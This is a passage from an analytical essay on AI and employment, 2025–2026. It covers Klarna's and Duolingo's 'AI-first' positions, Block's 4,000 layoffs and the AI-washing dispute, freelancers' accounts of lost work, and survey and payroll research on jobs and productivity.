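Klarna (2026) reported that its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was 27% higher than a year earlier. But on 18 August the company lowered its outlook and its shares plunged (Pizzolato, 2026). It also announced that its finance and marketing chiefs would leave.

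Growth then slowed to 12% in the third quarter, when revenue was $1.009 billion and the net loss was $65 million. *Klarna wächst rasant* (wallstreetONLINE, 2026) reported that profit had missed expectations and the new outlook was also disappointing, although Klarna (2026) said it was meeting or beating all its targets for the year. In February, Klarna had presented its falling headcount as proof that "you can do more with less", but the highlights of its November results cover customers, merchants and loan losses and include no staffing figure.

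### Duolingo's clarification

Duolingo's trouble came from its users. Braun (2025), in *Duolingo's CEO outlined his plan to become an 'AI-first' company*, quotes LinkedIn replies to the memo, including "AI first means people last" and a threat to cancel a subscription. People also filled the comments on the company's TikTok and Instagram posts with complaints about AI. Von Ahn added to the trouble by saying on a podcast that AI would teach better than human teachers but that schools would survive "because you still need childcare". Duolingo responded with a TikTok video in which von Ahn, facing a masked figure in a hoodie, explained that AI would let the company reach more people.

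In a clarification on LinkedIn on 22 May, he wrote, "I do not see AI as replacing what our employees do", and added that Duolingo was still hiring at the same speed as before. He promised workshops and time to experiment with the technology. Ivanova (2025), in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments*, called this a 180-degree turn from the company's position of a week earlier, but the memo was more than three weeks old and the change in position was much smaller.

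Von Ahn had already made employees the same promise in the memo. In the passages the press quoted from his clarification, he did not mention contractors or withdraw any of the five rules. Those rules never froze hiring, so continued hiring is compatible with them.

He did change his position on quality. The memo had accepted some loss of quality in exchange for speed, but in May he described AI as a way to work faster "at the same or better level of quality". A spokesperson added that Duolingo's learning experts directed all its AI-made content. This was a concession to users, at least in words, but Duolingo did not say whether it would slow down if quality slipped.

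In June von Ahn told the Financial Times that he had not expected so much "blowback". He said he should have been clearer, but he also blamed a general fear of AI taking jobs, and argued that every technology company was doing similar things while Duolingo had been open about it. Anyone who thought the memo announced layoffs of permanent staff had misread it. But another commenter whom Braun quotes objected to supporting "a company that replaces humans with AI", and that describes Duolingo's plan to stop paying contractors for work AI can handle. Von Ahn's point about openness suggests that he regretted how he had announced the policy more than the policy itself.

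Duolingo had not been cutting its permanent staff, so its "reversal" was a change in wording and a promise about quality.

The backlash did no visible lasting damage to the app's popularity. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reported that Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. Growth had been 23% in the second quarter, and Sanders (2026), in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, noted that it had now sped up for two quarters in a row. Von Ahn credited a strategy of putting teaching quality and user growth first. Revenue grew more slowly, by 13.7% to $309 million. The company also set aside $11.4 million for a staff bonus tied to user growth in the fourth quarter. These figures don't show how many contractors Duolingo still pays or how much of its course material AI now produces, and outsiders know little more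 than they did in 2025 about the part of the memo that most directly affected people's livelihoods.

Merchant does not appear to have commented on either company's change of tone. Ivanova expressed a similar view to his, writing that "AI-first" has "much more appeal to investors and managers than most regular people". The claim about investors has not held up well for Duolingo, whose shares fell 12% after its August 2026 results even though revenue beat forecasts, according to StockStory (2026). The shares recovered somewhat in November, rising nearly 8% to about $174 the morning after the third-quarter results and valuing the company at roughly $7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo (DUOL) Surges 7.8% After Q3 2026 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026). *The Market Called Duolingo an AI Casualty. Its Users Just Said Otherwise*, published by the stock-tip site Insider Monkey, attributes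 the earlier selling to a fear that free AI tutors would make a paid language app obsolete. An AI-first policy can make lessons cheaper to produce, but it gives learners no reason to pay for them if a chatbot teaches for free.

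## Block's layoffs and the evidence on AI and jobs, mid-2025 to late 2026

Klarna and Duolingo published very little about the people whose work their software took over. From mid-2025, Merchant collected accounts from such workers in *AI Killed My Job* by asking readers of his newsletter to send in their stories.

### What the workers describe

Merchant told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in an interview that translators had described to him how clients now hire them to check and correct AI output. Managers then argue that editing takes less skill than translating, and they pay less for it. He calls this "classic de-skilling".

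Tech workers complained more about how their jobs had changed. Managers ordered them to use AI without a clear business reason, and people who had taken pride in writing code were now supervising AI-generated code. Illustrators lost commissions outright. Many rely for income on pictures the public never sees, made for presentations or internal magazines. An AI image may be only 60 or 70% as good, but a manager who uses one internally risks no public complaint. According to Bateman and Merchant, illustrators and copywriters reported their biggest losses in this kind of work.

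Merchant admits that the series is "a little bit self selecting", so it can't show what share of translators lost work. The workers may also be wrong about why a client stopped contacting them. Some machine translation doesn't replace anyone. Merchant uses it when he travels, and he concedes that few tourists would have hired an interpreter for a week in Japan.

The accounts are more useful for showing how the losses happen, which researchers can then look for in larger data, as they have for translation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Teutloff and colleagues that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation tasks by 20 to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The size of the fall makes the translators' stories look fairly typical of the freelance market.

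### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

The most disputed AI layoff of 2026 was at Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App and owns Afterpay, an instalment-payment service like Klarna. On 26 February its co-founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 employees, reducing its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000, according to eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026). Dorsey called this "nearly half", though it is closer to 40%. Block dismissed people all at once, whereas Klarna had shrunk mainly by not replacing people who left.

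Dorsey wrote, "We're not making this decision because we're in trouble" (Peters, 2026, *Jack Dorsey's Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble*). He said gross profit was growing and profitability improving. His explanation was that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). He preferred one deep cut to a series of small ones, which he thought would be "destructive to morale". He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

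That prediction is a good example of what Merchant calls a permission structure, because it makes Block look early when it might otherwise have seemed harsh. But Dorsey, like von Ahn, presented the choice as his own, and he called the cut one of the hardest decisions in the company's history.

Many people suspected Block of AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Block had tripled its headcount between 2019 and 2022, and that the layoffs looked to some observers like a correction of over-hiring "with a new explanation". Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). DL News noted that the company had already made several rounds of layoffs without citing AI as the reason.

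Dorsey acknowledged the over-hiring and blamed it on his mistake of building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, which he said Block had corrected in mid-2024. His answer addresses the company's structure more than its headcount. Block still had more than 10,000 employees a year and a half after that correction, so it may well have had surplus staff to cut.

Some of the staff also doubted that software could replace them. The Guardian's *Current and former Block workers say AI can't do their jobs* (2026) opens with a product worker, called Mark in the article, at the company's anniversary party in September 2025. While executives presented a new internal AI tool, he wondered whether he was teaching Block's software to do his job. Workers like him have a stake in whether AI can replace them, but they also know what the work involves.

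AI may still have contributed to the layoffs. Block had invested heavily in AI tools and built its own, Goose, well before the announcement. Even Bloomberg Opinion (2026), which traced Block's difficulties to wider strategic and operational problems, accepted AI as one factor in the layoffs. To separate the causes, an outsider would need to know which teams Block cut and which of their tasks software now does.

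Merchant does not seem to have devoted a post to Block. His closest comment came in the July interview, where he brought up Sam Altman's remark that many companies were AI washing. Merchant described firms that lay off thousands of workers and credit AI when they may already have had other reasons for the cuts. He added that the power of the technology has rarely been the main question in 200 years of automation. He cares about what managers can do with it, including whether it helps them justify layoffs.

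On this view, AI washing is part of the AI jobs crisis, but the crisis then covers two situations with different consequences. AI caused the layoffs at Block if software took over the staff's work, but it changed only the explanation if Dorsey would have dismissed them anyway. Bateman raised a related difficulty, that a wave of layoffs based on an excuse should end once the technology disappoints. Merchant replied that he would not go so far as to call AI useless, and said it can do some work, such as coding, if people check the results.

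### What the share price shows

Block's shares rose more than 24% in after-hours trading that Thursday, according to *Jack Dorsey just halved the size of Block's employee base* (Loizos, 2026). Kurtenbach reported a gain of more than 20% before the market opened on Friday. Slashdot's *Jack Dorsey's Block Accused of 'AI-Washing'* (2026) quotes a figure of 15% from Entrepreneur magazine. Trading outside normal hours is thin and prices swing widely, so the lowest number may be the best guide.

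A rise of any of these sizes means investors expected Block to make more money than they had the day before, but it doesn't show that they believed in the AI. If the 4,000 employees cost Block an average of $200,000 a year each, cutting them would save $800 million a year, and shareholders would benefit whether software took over the work or the work had never been necessary. Dorsey also announced the layoffs in a shareholder letter while executives were stressing growth in gross profit, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the layoffs.

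Critics went further and inferred that Dorsey wanted to please investors. Slashdot quotes a commentator named Zamost, who argued that whether a company can use AI matters less than whether investors believe it soon will. Block's lagging share price gave Dorsey a reason to want a story that investors would like. But the shares rose after he had made the decision, so the rise doesn't show that he intended it.

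He also could not have counted on Block's stock jumping. Tangermann (2026) reports in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, examined how stock markets reacted to layoffs tied to AI and found an average return close to zero. Block's jump was therefore unusual. Ma's finding does not clear executives of the charge, though, because he also wrote that managers expect both job cuts and AI investment to raise their company's value, and they can act on that expectation even if it is usually wrong.

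### "Mostly making them miserable"

By September 2026 Merchant was asking what had become of the jobs apocalypse that Altman and Dario Amodei had been forecasting. Altman had already told a conference in Australia that he was "delighted" to have been wrong, according to Newport, a writer on technology and work. Merchant wrote that the apocalypse had arrived, "kind of", but more as misery at work than as mass replacement of workers.

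His main evidence was Glassdoor's analysis of employee reviews. Of the reviews that mentioned AI in 2019, 81% were positive about it. In 2026 only 43% were, with 4% mixed and the rest negative. Mentions of AI rose by 240% in the year to May 2026. Insurance claims adjusters were the most negative group, at 98%. Merchant attributed the gap between managers and staff partly to the fact that accountants and IT workers have to answer for work that AI helped to produce, while nobody disciplines an executive for an error in an AI-written memo.

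The 81% and 43% figures describe different workers and largely different technologies, so the fall does not mean that half of AI's admirers changed their minds. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, a reviewer who mentioned AI was probably describing a technology employer's products or an interesting project. In 2026, people whose managers have told them to use a chatbot mention AI in their reviews. The negative reviews also include opposite complaints, since 9% of the criticisms were that the company was moving too slowly on AI.

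Merchant slightly misread one result when he wrote that fear of job loss did not even make up a plurality of the complaints. At 20%, it was the largest category. The figure still supports his point that most of the unhappiness has other causes. If the 20% is a share of the negative reviews, about one in ten of all the 2026 reviews that mention AI complains about replacement.

Glassdoor's data can support only the "miserable" half of his claim. People whom no company hired have no employer to review, and Merchant notes that artists are probably underrepresented because so many work freelance. Measuring how many people AI has replaced requires employment data.

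### What executives told their central banks

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues used existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks, to put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms were using AI, more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected the number of people their firm employed over the past three years. The share was 89% in the United States and ranged from 81% in Australia to 95% in Germany. Across the four countries, 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

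Executives have less reason to boast about AI to a central bank than to shareholders, so the survey is good evidence that Dorsey's account of his company did not describe most others at the time. But its design could miss or understate job losses in several ways. The 90% is a share of firms, not jobs, and a few large employers could cut heavily without changing it much. The researchers also converted broad answers into numbers, counting any reduction of more than 5% as 7.5%. A cut as deep as Block's would enter their average at less than a fifth of its real size. They also asked about firms' own employment, so an executive who had let freelance translators' contracts lapse could truthfully have reported no effect.

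The same executives expected more change over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. That is far less than the job losses implied by Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment. But British executives, who were also surveyed in early 2025, had raised their estimate from 0.8% to 1.4% in less than a year. In a follow-up question, they expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Merchant had included such losses, which involve no dismissals, in his idea of a crisis from the start.

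Another survey of executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment. But larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth, and routine clerical jobs were in decline.

### New graduates and the average worker

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review of the wider research from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares unemployment among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with unemployment in the least exposed fifth. Since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 in the least exposed. If AI were already eliminating office jobs on a large scale, the increase should be clearly larger in the most exposed group. Erika McEntarfer,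 who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, and her co-authors also doubted companies that blame AI for layoffs, writing that some seemed to be correcting pandemic over-hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI.

The evidence was less reassuring about young people. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The best-known evidence that AI is partly responsible comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, who use records from the payroll company ADP. They estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. The researchers now publish regular updates covering 4.6 million workers, according to Fortune (2026).

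The timing is the main problem with blaming AI. Hiring in these occupations began to fall in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and before ChatGPT was released. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from colleagues. When Brynjolfsson's team added controls for such factors, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. This weakens the case that AI started the slump but makes it a more plausible cause of the later decline, because by 2024 the software was much better and many more companies were using it.

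These findings are compatible with growth in total employment. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) summarises the same Stanford team's work as showing that American employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in exposed occupations. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment would lower the total by only about 0.3%, which modest growth elsewhere would offset. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the government's household survey has too few respondents for researchers to study narrow age groups by AI exposure. This helps explain why researchers using the survey have found less of an effect.

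Freelance translators and illustrators are even harder to see in the standard data, because they are on nobody's payroll. These data miss most of the people at the centre of Merchant's reporting, so their accounts are compatible with the reassuring averages. The averages do contradict any suggestion that such losses are typical of the whole workforce, which Merchant no longer suggests in his September post.

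### Faster work

Most of this evidence describes companies using older AI, so a small effect so far is weak evidence that the effect will stay small. The executives in the four-country survey described three years that ended by January 2026. When von Ahn wrote his memo in April 2025, AI could not reliably finish a software task that takes a skilled person a day, and now it often can. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said in February 2026 that the company's best developers had used AI to write all their code that year, according to DL News. Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool. Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s, according to SIEPR.

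AI has made some work faster. In a study of call-centre agents that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant raised overall productivity by 15%. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. A manager could use such a tool to train beginners, or decide that experienced agents were no longer worth their higher pay.

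Programmers also gained. In one experiment that SIEPR cites, developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished their tasks 56% faster, and the less experienced gained the most. A separate paper found smaller effects of 10 to 30%, depending on the firm. But when researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the less skilled ones earned less than those without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business.

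Most of these experiments timed single tasks over a short period, and a company whose staff finish some tasks sooner does not necessarily earn more. SIEPR points out that the tasks AI can profitably speed up may be a small share of all work, and that steps where AI cannot help may delay the rest. If faster work brings in little extra revenue, managers have a reason to cut payroll instead.

Companies that buy AI have not generally cut jobs. SIEPR cites a study by the payments company Ramp in which firms that adopted business AI tools increased their employment by 10% over the next two years, with the heaviest spenders per employee driving the growth. The study shows that many managers kept hiring after their firms adopted the tools, but it does not prove that the tools created jobs, because growing companies may simply be more likely to buy AI.
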